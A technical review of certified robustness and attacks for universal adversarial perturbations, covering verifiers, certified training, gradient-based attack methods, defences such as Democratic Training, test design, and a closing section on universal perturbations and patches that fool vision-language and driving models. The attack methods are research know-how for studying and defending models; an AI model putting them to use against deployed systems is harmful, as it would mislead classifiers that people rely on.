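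A per-input verifier correctly finds that A and B can each be broken, but it does not identify which values of δ break them, so a more precise one would not help. If the classifier's margin (the true class's score minus the rival's) is 0.5 − δ on A and 0.5 + δ on B, the two margins add up to 1 for every δ, so at least one is always positive. The lowest margin on each image, −0.5, is not enough to show this.

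### Linear bounds in the shared perturbation

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, introduced a verifier that keeps δ in the formulas until it has considered all the images together. It has two stages:

1. For each image and each wrong class, compute a vector a and a number b such that the margin is at least a·δ + b for every δ in the ball.
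2. Find the δ in the ball that leaves the fewest images with positive bounds against every wrong class. The share of images that remain is the certified universal accuracy.

The first stage uses existing per-input verification software. The networks alternate linear layers, which need no approximation, with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's input z can have either sign within the ball, the software bounds the unit's output between two straight lines. The lower line is αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1, and the upper line joins the unit's outputs at the two ends of its input range. Substituting these lines through the whole network gives a bound that is linear in δ.

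A per-input verifier would take the lowest value of each bound, which for an l-infinity ball of radius ε is b − ε‖a‖₁. Zeng and colleagues instead pass the bounds to a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. One yes-or-no variable per image shows whether its bounds are all positive, and others identify the wrong class with the lowest bound. Standard optimisation software then finds the minimum number of correct images over all δ. For images A and B, that minimum would be one.

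The number of integer variables depends on the number of images and classes, not on the size of the network. An exact encoding would also need integer variables for the ReLU units, which is impractical even for networks with a few thousand units. The smaller encoding is less precise because every straight line adds slack. If the slack lowered both margins in the example by 0.6, the bounds would be −0.1 − δ and −0.1 + δ. Both are negative at δ = 0, so the certified accuracy would fall to 0%, although the true value is still 50%.

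The method does not depend on how the network was trained, so it also covers backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with the training data to make a fixed pattern trigger a chosen label. This pattern is a universal perturbation, and the certificate applies if its norm is within the limit.

### From a sample to the data distribution

A certificate covers only the images in the optimisation, whereas a universal attacker targets images that nobody has collected yet. Zeng and colleagues bridge the gap with a statistical guarantee. If the n images are independent random draws from the distribution, then with probability at least 1 − ξ,

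universal accuracy on the distribution ≥ certified accuracy on the sample − t

where t solves (1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

Let δ* be the worst vector for the whole distribution. Because δ* does not depend on the sample, accuracy on the sample under δ* is an average of independent results, so it is unlikely to exceed accuracy on the distribution under δ* by much. The certified figure is a lower bound on sample accuracy for every δ, including δ*, so it is also unlikely to exceed that distribution accuracy by much.

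For 95% confidence, the formula gives these deductions:

| Images in the sample | Deduction t |
|---|---|
| 10 | 48 points |
| 100 | 13 points |
| 1,000 | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points |

The published experiments put between 5 and 50 images into one optimisation, and a sample that small would lose most of its guarantee. To cover a larger test set, a verifier can split it into equal batches and certify each one separately. Xu and Singh (2024) prove in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* that the average of the batch results is a valid lower bound for the whole set. This calculation allows the attacker a new vector for each batch, which makes the attacker stronger than a universal one.

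Together, the two results let a verifier work through 10,000 test images in small batches and deduct only 1.2 points. Small batches still make the average itself more pessimistic. For example, images A and B score 0% in batches of one but 50% in a batch of two.

### Choosing the bounds for several images together

Zeng and colleagues' verifier fixes the slope α of every lower line one image at a time and considers the images together only afterwards, in its second stage. RACoon, the verifier in Banerjee and Singh's *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024), chooses the slopes jointly.

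The two-image example shows why this matters. Suppose that each margin comes from a single ReLU unit:

- margin on A = ReLU(0.7 − δ) − 0.2
- margin on B = ReLU(0.7 + δ) − 0.2

As before, these margins become negative above 0.5 and below −0.5. With a lower line of slope α, the bound for A is α(0.7 − δ) − 0.2. Its lowest value, at δ = 1, is −0.3α − 0.2, so a verifier that tunes the slope for A alone sets α = 0. It does the same for B. Both bounds are then −0.2 for every δ and no longer show that the two images fail at opposite ends of the range, which makes α = 0 the worst slope for the pair. With α = 1, the bounds are 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ, which prove that no δ breaks both.

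To find good slopes, Banerjee and Singh use a weighted average. Let the bounds on two images be a₁·δ + b₁ and a₂·δ + b₂, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The larger of two numbers is at least their weighted average, so for every δ in the l-infinity ball,

larger margin ≥ λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ − ε‖λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂‖₁

If the right-hand side is positive, no δ in the ball breaks both images. When the images are sensitive in opposite directions, a₁ and a₂ partly cancel, and a per-input verifier cannot use this cancellation. With equal weights, the right-hand side in the example is 0.7α − 0.2, so gradient ascent would move α towards 1. The proof is valid for any slopes and weights, so the ascent does not have to reach the maximum.

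The same inequality works for larger groups, but k images have 2ᵏ − 1 possible groups. RACoon limits the work as follows:

1. Run a per-input verifier and set aside every image that it certifies.
2. Of the remaining images, select the few that came closest to being certified (at most about ten).
3. Tune the slopes jointly for small groups of these images.
4. Pass all the bounds, old and new, to an optimisation like that of Zeng and colleagues.

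Because step 4 keeps the old bounds, the result is never worse than theirs.

### Gains and running times

Banerjee and Singh compared three verifiers on batches of 20 MNIST images or 10 CIFAR-10 images, and averaged the results over ten batches. They bounded all perturbations in the l-infinity norm. DiffAI, COLT and IBP are certified training methods, which produce networks that are easier to verify. Each cell gives certified universal accuracy, and the time is for one batch.

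| Dataset, network and training | Radius | Per-input verifier | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, ordinary | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% (2.7 s) | 54.0% (5.2 s) |
| MNIST, small, PGD | 0.10 | 70.5% | 72.0% (0.9 s) | 77.0% (4.3 s) |
| MNIST, small, COLT | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% (1.0 s) | 85.5% (2.7 s) |
| MNIST, large, DiffAI | 0.20 | 81.5% | 81.5% (2.2 s) | 91.5% (7.6 s) |
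| CIFAR-10, small, ordinary | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% (3.5 s) | 58.0% (7.2 s) |
| CIFAR-10, small, PGD | 3/255 | 21.0% | 26.0% (1.6 s) | 29.0% (5.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, small, IBP | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% (2.8 s) | 39.0% (6.8 s) |
| CIFAR-10, small, DiffAI | 8/255 | 16.0% | 20.0% (2.5 s) | 30.0% (7.1 s) |
| CIFAR-10, large, DiffAI | 3/255 | 17.0% | 20.0% (3.4 s) | 25.0% (11.9 s) |

Across 14 networks, Zeng and colleagues' method improved on per-input verification by 0 to 9.5 points. According to Xu and Singh, the gain was as high as 12% in Zeng and colleagues' own experiments. RACoon added another 3 to 22 points, with the largest gains on networks from certified training. RACoon took longer, but at most 12 seconds per batch in the main experiment and at most 25 seconds in tests with batches of up to 50 MNIST or 25 CIFAR-10 images.

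Each CIFAR-10 figure is based on only 100 images, so a gain of three points means three more certified images. RACoon is never worse by construction, but the typical size of its gains is uncertain.

One test used strings of 20 handwritten binary digits and applied the same perturbation to every digit in a string, as a scanner fault might. For one network at radius 0.3, the method of Zeng and colleagues proved that at most 11 digits would be misread on average. RACoon lowered this bound to 3.

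### Perturbations common to k inputs

Certified training exists because even a better verifier can prove little about a network whose bounds are loose. Earlier certified training methods train networks against per-input perturbations and greatly reduce clean accuracy. Xu and Singh present CITRUS as the first certified training method for universal perturbations.

Their starting point is the k-common perturbation, a vector in the ball that fools the classifier on at least k inputs. The sets of these vectors shrink as k grows, because a vector that fools five inputs also fools four. Let E(k) be the average loss when the attacker chooses a vector for each input separately, but only from the k-common ones. Let κ be the number of inputs that the worst universal perturbation fools. Then

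universal risk ≤ E(κ) ≤ E(κ − 1) ≤ … ≤ E(2) ≤ E(1)

The first inequality holds because the worst universal perturbation is κ-common, so the attacker can choose it for every input. The others hold because a smaller k gives the attacker more vectors to choose from. E(1) is close to the per-input risk that earlier methods try to reduce.

E(κ) would be the best of these bounds to train on, but finding κ would require knowing the worst universal perturbation. Xu and Singh use k = 2, which excludes any perturbation that fools only one input. In the two-image example, the 1-common set contains every δ above 0.5 or below −0.5, while the 2-common set is empty. A per-input method would change the network to protect both images, although no single perturbation can fool both.

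Finding every 2-common vector is still too slow, so Xu and Singh enlarge the set again, to all vectors that fool at least one image in the batch other than x. This set contains every 2-common vector, because a vector that fools at least two images must fool at least one besides x. The worst loss on x over the larger set is therefore an upper bound on the worst loss over the 2-common vectors. The method can thus protect x without searching for x's own adversarial perturbations.

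### Interval bound propagation and the final loss

CITRUS estimates the worst loss in a region with interval bound propagation (IBP), which per-input certified training had used before. IBP starts from a box that gives each pixel value a lower and an upper limit, and calculates limits for every unit in the next layer, then the next. In a linear layer, a unit's lower limit combines the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. A ReLU unit replaces negative limits with zero. At the output, the true class gets its lower limit and every other class its upper limit:

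IBP loss = ln(1 + sum over wrong classes i of exp(upperᵢ − lower_true))

IBP is fast and never underestimates the worst loss in the box, but it can badly overestimate that loss because it treats units as independent. If two units both equal z, a number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, yet IBP gives it a range from −1 to 1. Training on large boxes forces the network to keep such errors small, but lowers clean accuracy.

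SABR, an earlier per-input method, reduces the problem by finding an adversarial perturbation for each image and propagating only a small box around it. CITRUS borrows the small boxes but moves them to other images. For each batch it does the following:

1. For every image xⱼ, run 20 steps of PGD to find a perturbation vⱼ that raises the loss on that image. Keep vⱼ within radius ε − τ, where τ is the radius of the small boxes.
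2. For every pair of different images xᵢ and xⱼ, compute the IBP loss for xᵢ on a box of radius τ around xᵢ + vⱼ.
3. Add up these losses and update the weights.

With the usual batch of five, each image gets four boxes, one from each of the other images. A box adds little to the loss if the other image's perturbation does no harm to xᵢ. If the perturbation does harm xᵢ, the two images share a weakness that a universal attacker could use, and the update reduces that weakness.

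### Why training alone guarantees nothing

The inequalities are exact, but several approximations between them and the final loss can miss damaging vectors. PGD finds one perturbation per image, which may not be the worst, and the small box around it covers only part of the region that fools the image. The inequality for k = 2 applies within a batch only if the worst universal perturbation fools at least two images in that batch. A perturbation that fools 20% of all images fools fewer than two in about 74% of random batches of five.

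Other steps overestimate the risk, since IBP overestimates the loss inside each box and the sum of the losses is at least as large as the largest one. These errors need not cancel, so the training loss may be above or below the universal risk. Only running a verifier on the finished network gives a guarantee. Xu and Singh run RACoon on batches of five images and report the average over the whole test set. RaVeN, another verifier for shared perturbations, uses the same measure.

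### Results on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet

Xu and Singh compared CITRUS with three per-input methods: IBP on the full ball, SABR, and TAPS, which uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified universal accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | TinyImageNet, radius 1/255 |
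|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 59.41 | 48.94 / 39.05 | 25.92 / 18.50 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 65.38 | 52.38 / 41.57 | 28.85 / 21.53 |
| TAPS | 79.76 / 66.62 | 52.82 / 40.90 | 28.98 / 24.71 |
| CITRUS | 83.45 / 66.98 | 63.12 / 39.88 | 35.62 / 26.27 |

CITRUS clearly improves clean accuracy, which is 3.7 to 10.3 points above the best earlier method. Certified universal accuracy changes much less. CITRUS leads by 1.6 points on TinyImageNet, but is 1.7 points behind SABR on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. On MNIST, all four methods are within about a point of one another.

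Another experiment supports the idea behind the method. When Xu and Singh added a box around each image's own perturbation, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified universal accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%. The other settings showed a similar but smaller trade-off. Larger boxes and larger batches both tended to raise certified accuracy and lower clean accuracy, though increasing the batch size beyond a few images had little further effect.

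On one graphics card, CITRUS took 1,185 minutes to train for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, about five times as long as SABR's 238 minutes. Training on TinyImageNet took 3,583 minutes, or about two and a half days. Training time grows with batch size because each image needs a box for every other image in the batch. Verifying a trained network on the full test set took about 11 hours for CIFAR-10 and 18 for TinyImageNet.

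### What a certificate of 1.51% means

Xu and Singh also ran the verifier on networks from adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified universal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input PGD | 87.25% | 0.0% |
| Universal, one running perturbation | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Universal, one perturbation per class | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |

(The paper's introduction gives 35.62% for CITRUS in this comparison, which appears to be a slip, since that is its clean accuracy on TinyImageNet.)

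The 1.51% is the highest accuracy the verifier could prove for the class-wise network. A universal perturbation that fools the network on the other 98.49% of images may not exist. Certified training keeps the verifier's bounds tight, whereas adversarial training does not limit how loose they become from layer to layer. The PGD row suggests how large this effect can be. Its certified accuracy is zero, yet Shafahi and colleagues' PGD-trained network with the same clean accuracy kept 45.8% accuracy under per-input attack.

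The true universal accuracy of each network lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest attack tried. For the class-wise network, that range is 1.51% to the 94.8% that Benz and colleagues measured. For CITRUS, it is 39.88% to 63.12%, where the upper limit is its clean accuracy, which universal accuracy cannot exceed. The ranges overlap, so the certificates do not show which network would do better under the worst universal perturbation. They do show that CITRUS has a useful guaranteed minimum, though its clean accuracy is about 32 points lower.

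### Network size, radius and norm

These methods work on small networks. CITRUS uses a seven-layer network, and Banerjee and Singh say that RACoon, like other deterministic verifiers, does not scale to networks trained on ImageNet. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, offers probabilistic certificates instead. These certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, and smoothing makes each classification slower.

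The certified radius is also smaller for harder images. On CIFAR-10 it is 8/255, the radius that universal attacks commonly use. On TinyImageNet it is 1/255, a tenth of the usual radius for universal attacks on ImageNet, and even at that radius the best certified accuracy is only 26.27%. Xu and Singh add that CITRUS trains a network against a weaker attacker than earlier certified training does, which could give operators a false sense of security where per-input attacks are feasible.

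All the experiments use l-infinity balls, although Banerjee and Singh, and Xu and Singh, say their methods extend to other norms. RACoon needs a small change, replacing the term ε‖λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂‖₁ with ε times the l2 norm of the same vector for an l2 ball, or ε times its largest absolute entry for an l1 ball. The final optimisation can also handle both balls, since linear constraints describe the l1 ball and one quadratic constraint describes the l2 ball.

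CITRUS would need more changes for l1, because its boxes are small l-infinity balls. On CIFAR-10, even a box of radius 1/255 contains vectors that reach the l1 budget of 12. Small l1 balls around the perturbations would fit better. IBP could compute exact first-layer bounds from such a ball, using each unit's largest absolute weight instead of the sum of its absolute weights, and then use boxes for the later layers. None of the three papers reports certified universal accuracy for an l1 or l2 ball.

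## Stronger attacks and the retesting of defences (2020 to 2026)

Deterministic verifiers for universal perturbations handle only small networks, and the evidence for most defences comes from attacks that researchers have run against them. Most training defences date from 2017 to 2021. Attacks have improved since, so some older accuracy figures are doubtful.

### Adding up gradients before taking the sign

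The gradient attack of Shafahi and colleagues changes δ by a sign step after every batch, but the sign of the gradient often differs between batches. If five small batches give gradients of 0.9, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 for one pixel value, the gradients add up to 0.5, so the value should rise. Five separate sign steps instead lower it by a net three steps, because every step is the same size regardless of the size of the gradient.

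Gradients vary less between larger batches, but *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) found that very large batches weaken the attack again. The paper attributes this to the loss of small-batch noise, which helps the search escape perturbations that work on the images used to compute them but fail on new ones.

Its method, stochastic gradient aggregation, keeps the noise and avoids most of the cancellation. The attacker takes provisional steps on many small batches and adds up the gradients, then discards the provisional perturbation and takes one real sign step based on the sum. This needs more gradients per step, but the extra gradients alone do not explain the gain. In the paper's experiments, keeping the provisional perturbation while using the same number of gradients gave a clearly lower fooling ratio.

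### Making the network harder to fool during the search

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, look for a perturbation that also works on slightly altered versions of the network and the images. The attacker solves

max over δ in the ball of (1/n) Σᵢ L(wᵢ*, xᵢ* + δ, yᵢ)

where wᵢ* and xᵢ* are the weights and image, within small l2 distances of the originals, that give the lowest loss before δ is added. In practice, each batch shares one set of altered weights. The attacker first adjusts the weights to make the network more confident about the batch, then adjusts the images for the same purpose, and only then updates δ. The permitted distances grow during the run, so the problem starts easy and becomes harder. The finished perturbation goes onto ordinary images and attacks the original network.

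A perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of one set of weights or a few images will fail on the altered versions, so the search tends to find more general weaknesses. The order of the adjustments matters. Compared with making no adjustments, changing the images before the weights sometimes weakened the attack, and alternating between the two always weakened it.

### What the older attacks miss

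Zhang and colleagues ran old and new attacks on undefended ImageNet networks, with an l-infinity radius of 10. Each cell gives the fooling ratio on the 50,000 validation images, first for an attacker with 10,000 training images and then for one with 500.

| Attack | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm | 55.0% / 15.9% | 75.4% / 26.7% | 57.4% / 18.0% |
| Shafahi and colleagues' gradient attack | 86.1% / 55.4% | 92.8% / 73.1% | 90.3% / 18.9% |
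| Gradient aggregation | 88.5% / 68.1% | 97.8% / 92.6% | 92.9% / 43.0% |
| Maximin | 93.3% / 88.1% | 98.4% / 96.8% | 92.9% / 83.9% |

With 10,000 images, the attack of Shafahi and colleagues comes within about seven points of the maximin attack on all three networks. With 500 images, the older attack alone would have made the undefended ResNet-152 look fairly robust. The gradient-aggregation paper reports a similar result for that network with 500 images, 23.4% for the older attack and 52.1% for the new one.

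Lack of data is probably not the only reason. With the stated settings of 20 passes and batches of 125, the attacker updates δ only 80 times with 500 images, compared with 1,600 times with 10,000. More passes might have helped the older attack. The failed run on ResNet-152 used about 10,000 image gradients, but some tests of defended networks used even fewer. Mummadi and colleagues used 3,200 at each radius when they tested shared adversarial training. The networks and step sizes differ, so the comparison does not show how far their robustness figures would fall, but it is a good reason to repeat the test.

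An older attack can be stronger than a newer one. Gradient aggregation with momentum reached 94.0% on ResNet-152 in its own paper, slightly above the maximin result. Results also depend on implementation. The 2017 algorithm reached 84.0% on ResNet-152 in the original experiments but only 57.4% here.

Computing one perturbation for VGG-16 took 28 minutes with the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, 89 minutes with gradient aggregation and 141 minutes with the maximin attack. An evaluator can easily spend that long on a finished network, but a defender could not repeat the computation at every weight update.

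### Repairing a classifier with low-entropy images

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) starts from a measurement inside the network. For each hidden layer, the paper converts the units' outputs into positive numbers p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is high when many units respond about equally and low when a few dominate. In a ResNet-50, clean and perturbed images have similar entropy in the early layers but clearly different entropy in the deepest layers. Near the output, entropy is about 7.1 for clean images and 5.62 for images carrying a universal perturbation aimed at one label. If the logarithm is natural, about 1,200 and 280 equally active units would give these values.

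The perturbation alone, used as an input image, also has low entropy, and the perturbed images follow it more closely than they follow the original pictures. The paper concludes that a few features of the perturbation override those of the image. Democratic Training tries to make the network rely on many features again, which is where the name comes from. It fine-tunes a trained classifier as follows:

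1. Take a batch from a small set of clean images, at most 5% of the training data.
2. Change each image in several small steps that lower the entropy of a deep layer, keeping the total change within the norm limit.
3. Update the weights to lower α × (loss on the low-entropy images) + (1 − α) × (loss on the clean images), where α is between 0 and 1.

The perturbations in step 2 differ from image to image, so Democratic Training is a form of per-input adversarial training. Its inner objective is to lower entropy, whereas PGD raises the classification loss. The defender does not need to store a universal perturbation or know which label the attacker chose.

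Repairs took between 7 and 36 minutes on one graphics card. The seven test networks covered ImageNet, CIFAR-10, sign-language letters, everyday objects and satellite photographs. They lost about two percentage points of clean accuracy on average. The next table gives averages over six of the networks, leaving out the CIFAR-10 one. An attack succeeds when the network gives an image the attacker's chosen label.

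| Attack | Success before repair | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-UAP, a gradient attack from 2020 | 77.0% | 2.6% | 12.1% | 66.5% |
| Mummadi and colleagues' PGD attack | 49.7% | 0.9% | 27.3% | 73.4% |
| GAP, which trains a network to generate perturbations | 63.2% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 71.3% |
| Gradient aggregation | 79.0% | 2.9% | 11.9% | 66.2% |
| LaVAN, a visible patch covering 2% of the image | 60.1% | 1.4% | 23.2% | 68.5% |

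These are large improvements for so little data and time. However, the attacks used perturbations computed on the networks before the repair. The results show that the repair removes known weaknesses, but an attacker can look for new ones.

### New perturbations against the repaired networks

The paper also reports results from rerunning DF-UAP on the repaired networks with the same settings and target labels. Each cell gives the attacker's success rate followed by accuracy.

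| Repaired network and data | Perturbations from before the repair | Perturbations computed after it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.2% / 61.7% | 11.5% / 48.0% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 7.7% / 43.1% | 28.8% / 34.4% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.4% / 54.9% | 5.8% / 49.1% |
| MobileNet, sign language | 0.4% / 89.4% | 17.4% / 65.5% |
| ShuffleNetV2, everyday objects | 1.8% / 71.5% | 40.9% / 38.5% |
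| ResNet-50, satellite photographs | 4.8% / 78.6% | 36.9% / 55.9% |

The average success rate rises from 2.6% to 23.6%, and average accuracy falls from 66.5% to 48.6%. Clean accuracy after the repair is about 79%, so fresh perturbations still lower these networks' accuracy by around 30 points. The same attack succeeded on 77.0% of images before the repair, so the repair is still useful, but a defender should plan for the figures in the second column.

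The paper recomputed perturbations on the repaired ImageNet ResNet-50 with three attacks. The PGD attack of Mummadi and colleagues was the most successful, at 16.5%, compared with 11.5% for DF-UAP and 1.1% for GAP. On the original network, DF-UAP had been stronger than PGD (71.4% against 59.4%). A defence can therefore change which attack works best, so it is not enough to test it only with the attack that was strongest on the undefended network. The paper did not recompute perturbations with gradient aggregation.

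A further experiment added a term to the attack that keeps entropy close to normal, and the success rate on the repaired ResNet-50 was below 1%. These perturbations were almost certainly computed on the original network. With zero weight on the entropy term, the attack is ordinary DF-UAP, and its success rate was 0.1%, but DF-UAP reaches 11.5% when it attacks the repaired network directly. An entropy-aware attack on the repaired weights would better test the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

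### Which older defences have faced newer attacks?

Borkar and colleagues' selective feature regeneration has the most evidence from outside groups. Co and colleagues retested it in 2021, and the Democratic Training paper tested it and several other defences against targeted perturbations. The latter paper does not state whether new perturbations were computed for each defended network, which is an important omission given the results above.

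| Defence | Attacker's success | Accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 2.6% | 66.5% | −2.2 points |
| Selective feature regeneration | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on ten stored perturbations | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuning with untargeted PGD | 45.5% | 29.5% | −16.8 points |
| TRADES, a per-input adversarial training method | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 points |
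| DensePure, which denoises several copies and takes a vote | 1.0% | 80.2% | −12.1 points |
| Clipping of unusually large features | 55.9% | 15.0% | −7.3 points |

The PGD row comes from fine-tuning on the same small clean set as Democratic Training, so it should not count against adversarial training in general. Shafahi and colleagues' fully PGD-trained network kept 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The high accuracies for TRADES and DensePure are hard to compare with the rest because those two averages probably cover an easier set of networks. The six networks average about 81% on clean images, so a loss of 11 or 12 points would put their clean accuracy below the reported accuracy under attack.

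Zhang and colleagues tested three defences that clean the input. Under JPEG compression, the average fooling ratio was 67.7% for the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, 78.6% for gradient aggregation and 80.1% for the maximin attack. Testing only the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, the oldest of the three, would have made JPEG look more effective than it is. Under DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model, the ratios were 37.8%, 37.8% and 39.7%. DiffPure may itself change many of the predicted labels, and the comparison doesn't include clean images, so it is unknown how many of the changes the attacks caused.

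The main experiments on gradient aggregation and the maximin attack, and the Democratic Training comparison, did not test shared, universal or class-wise adversarial training, fictitious play, the HyperNeuron detector or Jacobian regularisation. The accuracies quoted for these defences, including 94.8% for class-wise training, therefore come from tests against older attacks. Xu and Singh's certificates for universal and class-wise training are low, but failing to prove that a network is robust does not show that an attack would succeed. The perturbation rectifying network had already failed when Borkar and colleagues attacked it through its gradients.

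### What a sound test needs

Published results show how much the design of a test can change the score.

| Choice | Example | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Fooling ratio on undefended VGG-16 with 500 images, without and with momentum | 58.5% | 86.1% |
| Starting point | Accuracy of Metzen and colleagues' network under old patches and new ones | 33% | 7% |
| Radius | Accuracy of the repaired ResNet-50 at radius 5 and radius 15 | 69.9% | 36.4% |
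| Target | Accuracy of the repaired VGG-19 under targeted and untargeted attacks | 43.1% | 36.9% |
| Norm | Share of clean accuracy that VGG-16 keeps with feature regeneration, under l-infinity and l2 | 93% | 75% |

The images used to compute δ should not appear in the test, because δ fits them too closely. If δ is computed from and tested on a single image, it becomes a per-input perturbation. On Mummadi and colleagues' street scenes, the radius an attacker needed against the shared-training network was 111.7 for a universal perturbation and 5.9 for a per-input one. Overlap between the attack and test images makes a defence look worse than it is, while using too few attack images usually makes it look better.

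An evaluator should compute perturbations on the finished defence with several attacks, starting points and step sizes, and report the lowest accuracy. To check that an attack uses enough steps, the evaluator can double the number until the result stops changing. A gradient-free attack can reveal masked gradients, but only if it is strong enough. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026), 64 generations of evolutionary search left an undefended ResNet-50 with 30.9% accuracy and an undefended vision transformer with 58.2%, so a defended network could withstand that attack without being robust.

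Against a model defended with Democratic Training, targeted DF-UAP perturbations gave 2.6% of images the attacker's label (the success rate), while untargeted ones changed 30.0% of predictions (the fooling ratio). The model's accuracy was similar under the two attacks, at 66.5% and 62.6% respectively. Most of the gap between 2.6% and 30.0% comes from the choice of measure, since an image can receive a wrong label without receiving the attacker's label. Evaluations should therefore report accuracy alongside both measures, so that targeted and untargeted attacks can be compared.

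Tests should include radii larger than the one used in training. The ResNet-50 in the table was repaired at radius 10, and its accuracy fell by about eight points between radii 5 and 10 but by 25 points between 10 and 15. These perturbations were computed against the original network, so new ones computed against the repaired network would probably lower all three accuracies.

The newer attacks still do not cover all three norms. Gradient aggregation and the maximin attack both use l-infinity limits in their experiments. LaVAN's patch concentrates its changes on a few pixels, as an l1 attack would, but with no limit on their size. Democratic Training's success against LaVAN is encouraging, but it does not show how accurate the defended model would be under any l1 limit.

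### Universal perturbations against vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) studied models that accept several images at once. The attack uses two perturbations of l-infinity radius 12, computed on one model and added to some of the images in each question. It makes correct answers less likely and draws the model's attention from the clean images to the perturbed ones, so the attacker does not need to control every image.

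Across seven models and five sets of questions, the average success rate was 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attacks. Six of the models were not used to compute the perturbations. Ishmam and colleagues count incorrect answers as successes. If the count includes questions that a model also gets wrong on clean images, the rates overstate the perturbations' effect.

They also tested two existing defences on one model and one set of questions. The attack's success rate fell only from 73.4% to 70.2% with one defence and 69.2% with the other. Both defences are designed to detect attackers who probe a system with many queries. A perturbation prepared in advance doesn't need these queries, so the failure was predictable and is weak evidence about defences built for universal perturbations.

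*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial patches on a simulated bus shelter and billboard against three driving models. A patch designed for one model kept 73% to 91% of its success on the others, and steered their output towards the attacker's goal in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames. No l_p norm limits these patches, and they were tested in simulation, but the results suggest that using a different model from the attacker's offers little protection.

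Neither study tests a model retrained to resist universal perturbations. The Democratic Training paper tests only seven convolutional image classifiers and leaves transformers and language models to future work. Whether training against a shared or running perturbation would protect a vision-language model remains an open question. The three driving models have between 7.5 and 8.8 billion parameters, roughly 300 times as many as ResNet-50, so even a method that only doubles the computation of ordinary training would need a great deal of it.
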